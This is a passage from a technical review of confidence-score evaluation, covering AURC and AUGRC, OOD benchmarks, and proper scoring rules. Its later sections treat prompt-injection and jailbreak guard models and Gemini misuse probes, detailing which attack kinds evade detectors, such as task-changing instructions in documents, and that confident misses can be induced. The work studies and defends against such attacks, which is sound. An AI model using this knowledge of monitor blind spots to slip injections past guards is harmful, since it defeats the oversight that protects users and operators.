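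Traub and colleagues object that this average gives far too much weight to confident errors. If the most confident of ten answers is wrong, that error alone makes the selective risk 1 when the system accepts one input, 1/2 when it accepts two, and so on. The error therefore adds (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / 10 = 0.293 to the AURC. An error in the second most confident answer adds 0.193, and one in the least confident adds 0.010.

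Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derive each error's weight for an unlimited supply of inputs in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. If G is the share of inputs with lower confidence than the error, the error's weight is −ln(1 − G). The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the confidence ranking and 4.6 for one ranked above 99% of inputs, and it has no upper limit.

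This weighting can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. The next table shows three classifiers on ten inputs each. AUROC_f is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The last column averages the generalized risk instead of the selective risk.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC_f | Average selective risk (AURC) | Average generalized risk |
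|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The first two classifiers have the same accuracy and the same AUROC_f, but one has twice the AURC of the other. The third makes more errors than the first and is worse at ranking them, but it has a better AURC.

Traub and colleagues found such a reversal on real data. On CIFAR-10, the DG-Res method, which learns its own score for abstaining, had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better than a method based on entropy, but its AURC was worse. A few of its 446 errors, made with very high confidence, caused this. Those images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the dataset.

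### Five requirements and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a score that covers all thresholds:

1. It reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.
2. If one of these improves and the other stays the same, the score improves.
3. Its measure of ranking has a plain meaning, as AUROC does.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one that is not a probability.
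5. It works with error measures other than right or wrong, such as those for image segmentation.

AURC fails the second and third. AUROC_f has a clear meaning but ignores accuracy, so a classifier could score well by making many errors that are easy to spot. The proposed replacement is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), the quantity in the last column above. When answers are simply right or wrong, it equals

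AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

where acc is the accuracy. To see where the formula comes from, draw two inputs at random. AUGRC is the probability that the first is an error and has higher confidence than the second. The first term covers the cases where the second answer is correct. The other term covers those where both are wrong, and the first is the more confident half of the time. (On ten inputs, averaging over ten thresholds gives slightly more than the formula, 0.11 instead of 0.10 for the first classifier.)

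AUGRC weights each error by G, the share of inputs with lower confidence. An error with higher confidence than 99% of inputs therefore counts about twice as much as one at the median, compared with almost seven times as much in AURC.

The formula also shows how accuracy trades off against ranking:

| Accuracy | AUROC_f | First term | Second term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.0180 | 0.0050 | 0.0230 |
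| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.0143 | 0.0013 | 0.0155 |

The second classifier scores better because it makes half as many errors, even though its confidence predicts them less well. The first would need an AUROC_f of 0.88 to match it. Even with random confidence scores, the second would get 0.025, almost as good as the first. These scores are averages over every level of coverage, so a hospital that will only automate the easiest third of its cases might still be better off with the first classifier. In that situation, Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only the relevant range of coverage.

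Ranking 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of six image datasets. On CIFAR-10, DG-Res moved from eighth place to third. Repeated resampling of the test images indicated that the changes were not due to chance. They show that the choice of measure matters in practice, but the reason to prefer AUGRC is the reversals that AURC allows.

### FD-Shifts: any wrong answer is a failure

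Out-of-distribution inputs fit into this scheme if every answer to an input from an unknown class counts as an error. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach in FD-Shifts, the benchmark that Traub and colleagues later used. Researchers working on uncertainty, learned confidence scores and outlier detection had developed separate tests, although all three groups aim to detect wrong predictions.

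FD-Shifts tests a classifier on familiar images, corrupted images, new subtypes of familiar classes, and new classes. A corrupted image of a cat still has a correct label, so it counts as a failure only if the classifier mislabels it and the system accepts the answer. Accepting an image from a new class is always a failure. In the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues remove familiar images that the classifier mislabels, so flagging them neither improves nor worsens a confidence score's results.

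Plain softmax confidence was the best score or close to it in most of these tests, with new classes as the main exception. The later results of Traub and colleagues for a CIFAR-10 classifier show the same division. The figures are AUGRC, so lower is better:

| Test inputs | Confidence | Largest logit | Best of 13 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0049 | 0.0056 | 0.0041 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.060 |
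| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.166 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.291 | 0.288 | 0.287 |

The largest logit came last of the 13 scores on ordinary errors and first on two of the three outlier collections.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains why one score is unlikely to be best for every task. The best score for avoiding errors is the expected error on each input, while the best score for detecting outliers is p_ood(x) / p_id(x), which compares how common an input is among outliers with how common it is among familiar data and doesn't depend on the classifier's task. The two scores disagree on typical but ambiguous images, such as the desk that fits several ImageNet classes. In the paper's tests of 14 methods on images with many human labels each, some methods ranked near the top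 on one task and near the bottom on another.

### Detectors across architectures and kinds of shift

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) describe *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first released in 2025, as the largest comparison of OOD detectors by AURC and AUGRC. They followed the FD-Shifts protocol with VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned. The in-distribution datasets had between 10 and 200 classes. They used CLIP, a separate image model, to measure how far each outlier dataset lay from the in-distribution data, and a clustering algorithm to sort the outlier datasets into near, middle and far.

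For each setting, they looked for groups of scores that a statistical test could not tell apart from the best:

| Inputs to catch | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | Confidence, generalised entropy | Confidence, several entropy scores |
| Near outliers | Energy, largest logit, nearest neighbours | GradNorm, reconstruction error |
| Middle and far outliers | Nearest neighbours, distance to the decision boundary, similarity to a typical class member | GradNorm, reconstruction error |

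Reconstruction error measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features reproduce a new input's features. Confidence and entropy best predicted ordinary errors on both networks, but the best outlier score depended on the network and the distance.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to how the features are arranged. In the convolutional network trained on 200 classes, features clustered tightly around each class average, so similarity to that average separated familiar images from outliers. The transformer's features were less tightly clustered, probably because they kept structure from its earlier training. But the networks differ in both architecture and training history, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference matters. The transformer's earlier training may also have included some of the outlier classes.

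The number of classes also mattered. *Monte Carlo dropout* averages many predictions, here 50, each made with random parts of the network switched off. It worsened the best AUGRC from 0.0039 to 0.0045 on ordinary CIFAR-10 errors, but improved it from 0.097 to 0.091 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

### The share of outliers in the test

The SVHN row in the FD-Shifts results looks alarming next to the CIFAR-100 row, at 0.291 and 0.166. Most of the difference comes from the number of images. If a classifier labels all familiar inputs correctly and a share s of the test inputs are outliers, the formula becomes

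AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × s × (1 − s) + s² / 2

Even a perfect detector gets s² / 2, because the average includes thresholds so low that the system has to accept outliers. With an AUROC fixed at 0.90, the score changes as follows:

| Share of outliers | Perfect detector | AUROC of 0.90 | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.25 |
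| 75% | 0.281 | 0.300 | 0.375 |

The CIFAR-10 tests contain about 8,500 correctly labelled familiar images. A perfect detector would have an AUGRC of 0.146 with CIFAR-100's 10,000 outliers and 0.284 with SVHN's 26,032. The reported figures imply that softmax confidence had an AUROC of about 0.92 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on SVHN, so it was better at detecting SVHN images even though its AUGRC on them was much worse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this problem by ranking methods within each dataset before combining the results.

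A change in the mix can also reverse a ranking when the test includes ordinary errors. Suppose score A has an AUROC of 0.90 for ordinary errors and 0.80 for outliers, and score B has 0.70 and 0.90. With 100 errors and ten outliers, A's overall AUROC_f is 0.89 and B's is 0.72. With 100 errors and 1,000 outliers, A's is 0.81 and B's is 0.88. B ranks higher when outliers outnumber errors by more than two to one, so using a benchmark with thousands of outliers may lead to choosing the wrong score for a system that rarely receives them.

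The effect on a deployed system is just as large. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and half of all outliers, and 3% of the accepted familiar inputs get a wrong label. If every accepted outlier counts as an error, the selective risk is 36% when half of all inputs are outliers and 3.5% when 1% are. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to systems that receive that mix of inputs. If evaluators report acceptance and error rates separately for familiar inputs and outliers, readers can calculate the risk for their own mix.

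### One threshold or two

If one score is best for detecting errors and another for detecting outliers, a system can use both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an input only if its outlier score and its confidence score each pass their own threshold. Their test sets mix outliers with familiar images, some of which the classifier gets wrong, and they measure coverage over the familiar images only.

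For a CIFAR-100 classifier, adding the best second score to confidence lowered the AURC from 0.368 to 0.313 on far outliers, but only from 0.203 to 0.196 on near ones. These are best-case figures because, at each level of coverage, the calculation uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk on the test data, so adding a second score can never make the result worse.

A smaller experiment set the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-10 as outliers, then tested on MNIST digits. The measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision here is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. ReAct is an outlier score that limits unusually large activations.

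| Score | Thresholds set in advance | Thresholds chosen on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The second score added about one point when the thresholds came from other outliers. Setting the thresholds with knowledge of the test outliers would have added almost six more, so finding a threshold that suits unseen outliers was the harder problem. Conformal methods can provide a guarantee for a threshold, under assumptions about future inputs.

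### The case for proper scoring rules

AURC and AUGRC use only the order of the confidence scores. If a classifier's confidence were 0.99 on its best answers and 0.98 on its worst, both measures would be the same as if it ranged from 0.99 to 0.10. *Proper scoring rules* also grade the numbers. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. Let p be the stated probability that an answer is wrong, and let y be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, with y = 1 for every outlier. The two usual rules are

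Brier score = mean of (p − y)²

log loss = mean of −log(probability given to what happened)

A classifier that is 95% confident about an outlier has p = 0.05, which adds 0.90 to the Brier total and 3.0 to the log loss. At 50% confidence, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.69. The Brier penalty for each input never exceeds 1, but log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate it as they dominate AURC.

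The Brier score also measures the loss from deciding when to abstain. Suppose abstaining on a right answer incurs a loss of c and accepting a wrong one incurs a loss of 1 − c. Abstaining when p, the predicted probability of error, exceeds c minimizes the expected loss. If every c from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average loss is (1 − p)² / 2 for a wrong answer and p² / 2 for a right one, which is half the Brier score. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) describes both rules as such averages over different distributions of c, and notes that the area under the ROC curve is not a proper rule.

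In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds that evaluators should judge forecasts over a range of thresholds and base rates. They found that papers at major machine-learning conferences mostly use a single threshold or only the top-ranked cases. They also offer a version of the Brier score that covers a limited range of thresholds, since few users face every possible trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

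Two simulations in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) illustrate the argument. In one, three sets of probabilities ranked the cases in the same order and had the same accuracy, 0.769, but their Brier scores and log losses differed. In the other, 10% of cases were positive, and the threshold with the highest F1 also had the highest total cost of the five thresholds under the assumed costs.

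Traub and colleagues reject proper scoring rules for evaluating selective classification. The rules need a probability, so they can't be applied to an energy or a Mahalanobis distance without first converting it into one. They also measure ranking and calibration together, so a score that ranks errors better can get a worse Brier score because it is poorly calibrated. Combining the two is a drawback if the system only compares scores with a threshold fitted on validation data, but an advantage if a person or another program will act on the stated probability.

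Proper scoring rules also depend on the share of outliers, but adjusting for that share is simple because they average over single inputs. If the Brier score is 0.06 on familiar inputs and 0.40 on outliers, it is 0.23 for an equal mix and 0.063 when outliers make up 1% of inputs.

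## Prompt-injection detectors that are confident about the attacks they miss

A stated probability matters most when another program acts on it without a further check, as happens with *guard models*. A guard model is a separate classifier that scores a language model's inputs or outputs. The application blocks whatever scores above a threshold and passes on the rest.

Many guards screen for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker's instruction diverts a language model from its task. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides it in material the model reads, such as an email it has to summarise. A *jailbreak* instead aims to make the model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse.

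### Calibration of guard models under jailbreaks

Some guards are small networks with one output for "safe" and one for "attack". Others are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", and their attack probability comes from a softmax over the logits of those two words alone. For example, logits of 5 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe" give an attack probability of 1.8%.

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards of this kind on 12 benchmarks. Even the best guards had an average calibration error of 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on models' responses. Several guards, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

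A calibration error does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident, but overconfidence alone cannot explain that last figure. An F1 score of 92.8% implies an accuracy of at least 86.6%, so at most 13.4% of the answers were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong answers. If both figures describe the same predictions, most of the error came from answers in which WildGuard had too little confidence.

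Corrections after training helped only a little. Temperature scaling lowered WildGuard's average error on prompts from 14.4% to 14.0%. *Contextual calibration*, which measures a guard's bias on a blank input and divides it out, lowered Llama Guard 2's error from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so this correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt.

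### A threshold frozen on one benchmark

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts from one benchmark of direct injections. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. Biswas then kept them fixed while testing the detectors on other kinds of attack, much as an operator would choose a threshold using available data and keep it when new attacks appear.

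The table gives the share of attacks missed:

| Attacks | Number | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, same benchmark | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Documents with harmful instructions | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Documents with task-changing instructions | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

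The instructions in the last row override the model's task without containing anything harmful, for example by telling it to answer in another language. All three detectors did worst, or tied for worst, on these instructions, though they caught jailbreaks well. Biswas attributes the misses to the detectors responding to harmful content rather than to the presence of an instruction in a document. But the change in attacks is only part of the problem, since every detector already missed more than half of the attacks in the benchmark used to set its threshold.

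The false-alarm rate also rose above 1%. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of harmless documents and 46.0% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of injections. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 14.5% of the documents and 19.2% of the prompts, and the smaller one flagged 2.7% and 13.0%.

Better thresholds would not have fixed these detectors, because their scores barely separated the task-changing instructions from harmless documents, with AUROCs of 0.424, 0.625 and 0.585. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the detectors missed 99.3%, 96.0% and 100% of the attacks. They had missed fewer at the frozen thresholds only because those thresholds flagged more of the harmless documents.

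A general language model that Biswas prompted to act as a detector failed differently. Its AUROC on the same attacks was 0.909, but at its frozen threshold it missed 80.5% of them and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. For this detector, a lower threshold would catch more attacks, although the AUROC does not show how many more at a 1% false-alarm rate.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also found detectors with a high AUROC that performed poorly under strict limits on false alarms. It calls this a calibration problem and suggests testing temperature scaling. But temperature scaling cannot change the order of a two-class detector's scores, so if the operator resets the threshold to the same false-alarm rate, the detector catches the same attacks as before.

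Biswas's study is small, with a single author, three main detectors and one source of documents. Some of its attack sets are too small to estimate rates precisely. For example, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 13 of the 60 harmful instructions, so the 95% interval for its miss rate is 11.7% to 33.3%.

### How confident the misses are

A miss rate counts all missed attacks equally, whether the detector was unsure about them or gave them a score of zero. Biswas therefore defines *severity*. If p is the detector's attack probability,

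S = mean of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

Suppose five attacks score 0.9, 0.6, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.003, and the threshold is 0.028. The detector misses the last three, so its miss rate is 60%, and its severity is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.997) / 3 = 0.989. Neither figure depends on how many harmless inputs the test contains.

Every severity figure Biswas calculated was between 0.99 and 1.00, while miss rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.97. The test with the lowest miss rate has no severity figure because it had only four misses. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model missed far more attacks than the larger one, but their severity was almost the same. Biswas argues that abstaining on uncertain inputs would not help, because the detectors classify the missed attacks with high confidence.

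These severity values are high partly because a missed attack must score below the threshold t, so severity always exceeds 1 − t. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, that lower bound is 0.996. Scores spread evenly between zero and the threshold would give a severity of 0.998, and the measured values were 0.998 and 0.999. Biswas acknowledges the lower bound and adds that missed attacks scored, on average, between two and thirty times lower than the threshold.

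Biswas discarded two earlier versions of the experiment as invalid, and severity was near 0.99 in those too. One counted harmless instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, as attacks. A severity near one is therefore weak evidence by itself when the threshold is very low. It would be more informative for a detector with a threshold of 0.5, where misses could have a severity anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

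Some of the attacks that the detectors missed were working attacks. Biswas ran the document injections against two small language models that had no other defence, and 41% succeeded against one model and 43% against the other. Missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones. Biswas also showed that an attacker can deliberately cause confident misses.

### Why a pooled calibration error can hide every miss

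Developers who check calibration usually pool attacks and harmless inputs. They sort all N inputs into bins by attack score and compute

pooled error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|

where n_b is the number of inputs in bin b. Biswas proves that this error can approach zero while every miss is confident. Suppose a detector misses m attacks and gives each a score of at most ε, a small number. The argument takes four steps:

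1. Multiplying a bin's averages by n_b turns them into sums. The bin therefore contributes |sum of its scores − number of its attacks| / N to the pooled error.
2. A missed attack with score p adds p − 1 to the difference inside the bars. The size of this number is at most 1, so one miss contributes at most 1/N and all m misses together contribute at most m/N.
3. Severity averages over the m misses alone. Each has 1 − p of at least 1 − ε, so severity is at least 1 − ε however many harmless inputs there are.
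4. If m stays fixed and the number of harmless inputs grows, m/N tends to zero and severity does not change. If the harmless inputs also have accurate scores, the whole pooled error tends to zero.

The pooled error can be zero even when a detector misses every attack. Suppose a detector gives all of 10,000 inputs a score of 0.001, and ten of them are attacks. The average score and the share of attacks are both 0.001, so the pooled error is zero. But at any threshold above 0.001, the detector misses all ten attacks, each with a severity of 0.999.

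The clearest measured case is the larger Prompt Guard 2 on the 60 harmful instructions and 778 harmless documents. Its pooled error was 0.062, only slightly lower than the 0.072 that a detector would have had by giving every input a score of zero, since attacks made up 7.2% of this test set.

Biswas also calculated the calibration error on the attacks alone, where the correct score is always 1, and got 0.907. No score can exceed 1, so the difference between the correct score and the average score has the same sign in every bin, and the calibration error equals one minus the overall average score. The attacks therefore had an average score of 0.093.

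The 0.907 figure covers all 60 attacks, although the detector missed only 13. It caught the other 47, whose scores averaged only about 0.12, because its threshold was 0.004. The scores were still useful for ranking inputs, with an AUROC of 0.894, but an application that treated a score of 0.12 as "probably safe" would have let through most of the attacks that the threshold caught.

A detector can have a large error on attacks and still be calibrated in the usual sense. The detector that gives every input 0.001 is perfectly calibrated if one input in 1,000 is an attack, yet its error on attacks is 0.999. It fails because it cannot tell attacks from harmless inputs. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold show this directly, and severity measures how low the missed attacks scored.

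### Holding out whole datasets

Biswas varied the attacks at a fixed threshold, while Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, varied the datasets a detector was trained on. Fomin used 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, to train activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Fomin counted two closely related datasets as one, leaving 17.

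In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test prompts are different but come from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with a stricter test that trains the probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. For probes on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

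Part of that drop could come from the calculation, which pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and those scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On one mixture of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On another mixed dataset, it fell from 97.9% to 96.7%.

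A classifier can label a prompt correctly just by recognising its source, because six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A simple classifier identified the source from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of both. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

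Detection rates on the same dataset can also differ widely between language models. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of injections hidden in the output of software tools without having trained on that dataset, while probes on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Removing only one dataset from training may still leave the test too easy, because the other datasets contain similar attacks. When Fomin removed every dataset of plainly harmful requests, accuracy on such requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

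Fomin also tested two released detectors, ProtectAI's and one from the company deepset, at their standard thresholds. The table gives the share of each kind of input flagged, with the probe tested on held-out datasets:

| Inputs | ProtectAI | deepset | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.0% | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% | 96.6% | 68.0% |
| Indirect injections | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 68.0% |
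| Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 100% | 79.0% |
| Harmless prompts | 4.2% | 82.4% | 6.5% |

The deepset detector catches 99.8% of harmful requests, but its 82.4% false-alarm rate means it would block most ordinary use. ProtectAI's detector catches none of the harmful requests, which matters less because a plain request for something harmful contains no injection. However, it also catches only 8% of indirect injections, which it is meant to detect. In Biswas's experiment, the same detector caught 31% to 35% of document injections, at a threshold that also flagged about 40% of harmless documents.

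Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and the comparison favours Fomin's own probe. The test also measures only how detectors perform when the dataset changes. Fomin points out that a detector that does well on the test may still fail against an attacker who adapts to that detector.

### Scoring harmfulness and adversarial form separately

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduces BELLS, a benchmark that classifies prompts by harmfulness (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether the request is direct or written as a jailbreak. It treats these separately because harmful requests don't always look like attacks, and harmless ones can use the wording of a jailbreak. It contains 990 direct prompts, split equally between the three levels of harm, and more than 5,000 jailbreak prompts.

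The BELLS score combines three of the resulting rates:

score = ¼ × share of disguised harmful prompts caught + ¼ × share of direct harmful prompts caught + ½ × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate covers direct benign prompts only. Mariaccia and colleagues report results for borderline prompts and disguised benign prompts separately, because people disagree about whether a guard should flag them. These are some of the results from early 2025:

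| System | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Direct harmful prompts caught | False alarms | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked to classify prompts | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's main table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. The order here matches its separate results for each category of harm.)

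LLM Guard caught four in five disguised prompts but almost no direct ones, so it was detecting the disguise rather than the harm. It would have scored close to NeMo on a test with only disguised prompts. The choice of test partly explains the contrast, because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks and injections, not harmful content in general. GPT-4 may also have had a slight advantage because it helped label the prompts.

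The single score hides much of this detail. A system scores 0.5 if it flags nothing or if it flags everything. LLM Guard, at 0.700, raises no false alarms but misses nearly all direct requests. The score is also weighted as if half of all inputs were harmful, a far larger share than most chatbots receive.

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general language models detect misuse better than specialised guards. *BELLS-O*, a 2026 successor by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia that covers 28 systems from 17 providers, found that this no longer held for harmful content. The best specialised guards caught about 95% of it and the general models 94%, both with few false alarms, and the guards cost about a tenth as much. General models were still better at detecting jailbreaks, but they cost 10 to 50 times as much.

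### Guards built to make fewer confident errors

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, introduced LLaDA-Guard, a guard for harmful content that does not predict the label directly. It hides parts of a message, estimates how well each label helps to reconstruct them, and computes

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

The probability of "unsafe" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). This conversion assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common, so it overstates the probability where unsafe messages are rare.

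Across seven datasets, LLaDA-Guard had an average calibration error of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the largest version of Qwen3Guard, a leading conventional guard. Lek and colleagues also measured the *overconfident error rate*, the share of all inputs that a guard labels wrongly with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard's rate was also lower than Qwen3Guard's.

The overconfident error rate counts confident false alarms as well as confident misses, and it falls when a guard makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two guards are each tested on 100 attacks, and one misses 1 while the other misses 50. If every missed attack scores 0.001, both guards have a severity of 0.999, but their overconfident error rates are 1% and 50%. Unlike severity, however, the rate depends on the share of attacks in the test.

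In Biswas's test, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of the harmless prompts that contain injection-like words. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of them, but this does not show that it can catch injections, because none of these prompts is an injection.

Biswas recommends training detectors with a penalty on confident misses. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, use a related penalty to deal with unfamiliar input formats. Every public guard they tested had a calibration error above 30 percentage points on at least one format it had not trained on, such as a log of an AI agent's actions. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and agent logs, and trained a small guard to treat the versions of each case alike. The training loss has three terms. One is the usual cross-entropy, and another, a contrastive term, draws together the guard's internal representations of the versions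 of a case that share a label. The third is a penalty on badly calibrated confidence:

λ_over × max(0, c − r − δ₊)² + λ_under × max(0, r − c − δ₋)²

Here c is the guard's confidence on one version of a case, and r is the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions. The margins δ₊ and δ₋ allow small differences between c and r, and λ_over is larger than λ_under, so the penalty is larger for overconfidence. With no margins, a confidence of 0.95 and an r of 0.60 give a penalty of 0.12 × λ_over. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, training lowered the guard's average calibration error by 35 points and raised its F1 score by 45.

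The penalty is as large for a confident false alarm as for an equally confident miss, because c is the confidence in whichever label the guard chooses. The penalty can also be zero for a confident miss. If the guard labels an attack "safe" with a confidence of 0.95 in one format and "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.95 in all the others, then c equals r and the missed version receives no penalty. Only the other two terms of the loss can then correct the mistake.

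## Activation probes that watch for misuse of Gemini

Fomin's activation probes lost accuracy on datasets they had not trained on. Probes in a commercial product also have to handle long inputs, such as whole code repositories, though their training examples are usually short. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, and flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it added misuse probes to its public versions of Gemini.

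### From activations to one score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. The probes use activations from a layer halfway through the model. Gemini has to compute these anyway to answer the prompt, so a probe needs less than one ten-thousandth of the compute that a second language model would need to classify the prompt.

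The simplest probe multiplies the activations xⱼ of each token by learned weights w and averages the results over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Averaging token scores hides a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose each token of the passage scores 5 and every other token scores −1. If the passage has 100 tokens and the whole prompt has 200, the average is 2. If the whole prompt has 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no harmful passage.

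Taking the highest token score gives 5 in both cases, but a long prompt has more tokens that could score high by accident. If one in a million harmless tokens scores high, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

*Attention probes* take a weighted average over the tokens, with weights set by a softmax, but a token with a high logit still gets less weight as the input gets longer. If one token has a logit of 10 and all the others have 0, it gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2.4% among 900,000.

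Kramár and colleagues tried two main alternatives. *MultiMax* has several scoring functions, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. The other design, a rolling-window probe, computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. With equal weights, a single accidental 5 among scores of −1 gives a window average of −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 5 still give 5. They selected the rolling-window probe for their further experiments.

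They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. They trained each design 100 times, starting from different random weights each time, and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data.

### Nine test sets and one weighted error

The test covers four kinds of harmless input and five kinds of attack:

| Test set | Contents | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Everyday coding requests | False alarm | 50 |
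| Ordinary long prompts | Coding requests padded with code, over 900,000 tokens on average | False alarm | 50 |
| Short security questions | Harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as explaining a past data breach | False alarm | 2 |
| Security conversations | Harmless discussions over several messages | False alarm | 2 |
| Short attacks | Requests for help with a cyberattack | Miss | 5 |
| Long attacks | Such requests placed before, after or among large amounts of code | Miss | 5 |
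| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that become harmful over several messages | Miss | 5 |
| Jailbreaks | Disguised attacks from known methods | Miss | 5 |
| Automated red teaming | Attacks disguised by a language model | Miss | 5 |

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold using only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. Even these differed from the test data, since none of the ordinary validation prompts involved coding and all the test prompts did. A threshold fitted to the test data would have been adjusted to changes that occur without warning once a probe is deployed.

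Some test sets are small. The false-alarm rates on security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so each false alarm probably adds 1.6 percentage points.

To choose thresholds and compare classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combine the rates into a weighted error. Their published totals match this calculation:

weighted error = (50 × A + 5 × M + 2 × S) / 57

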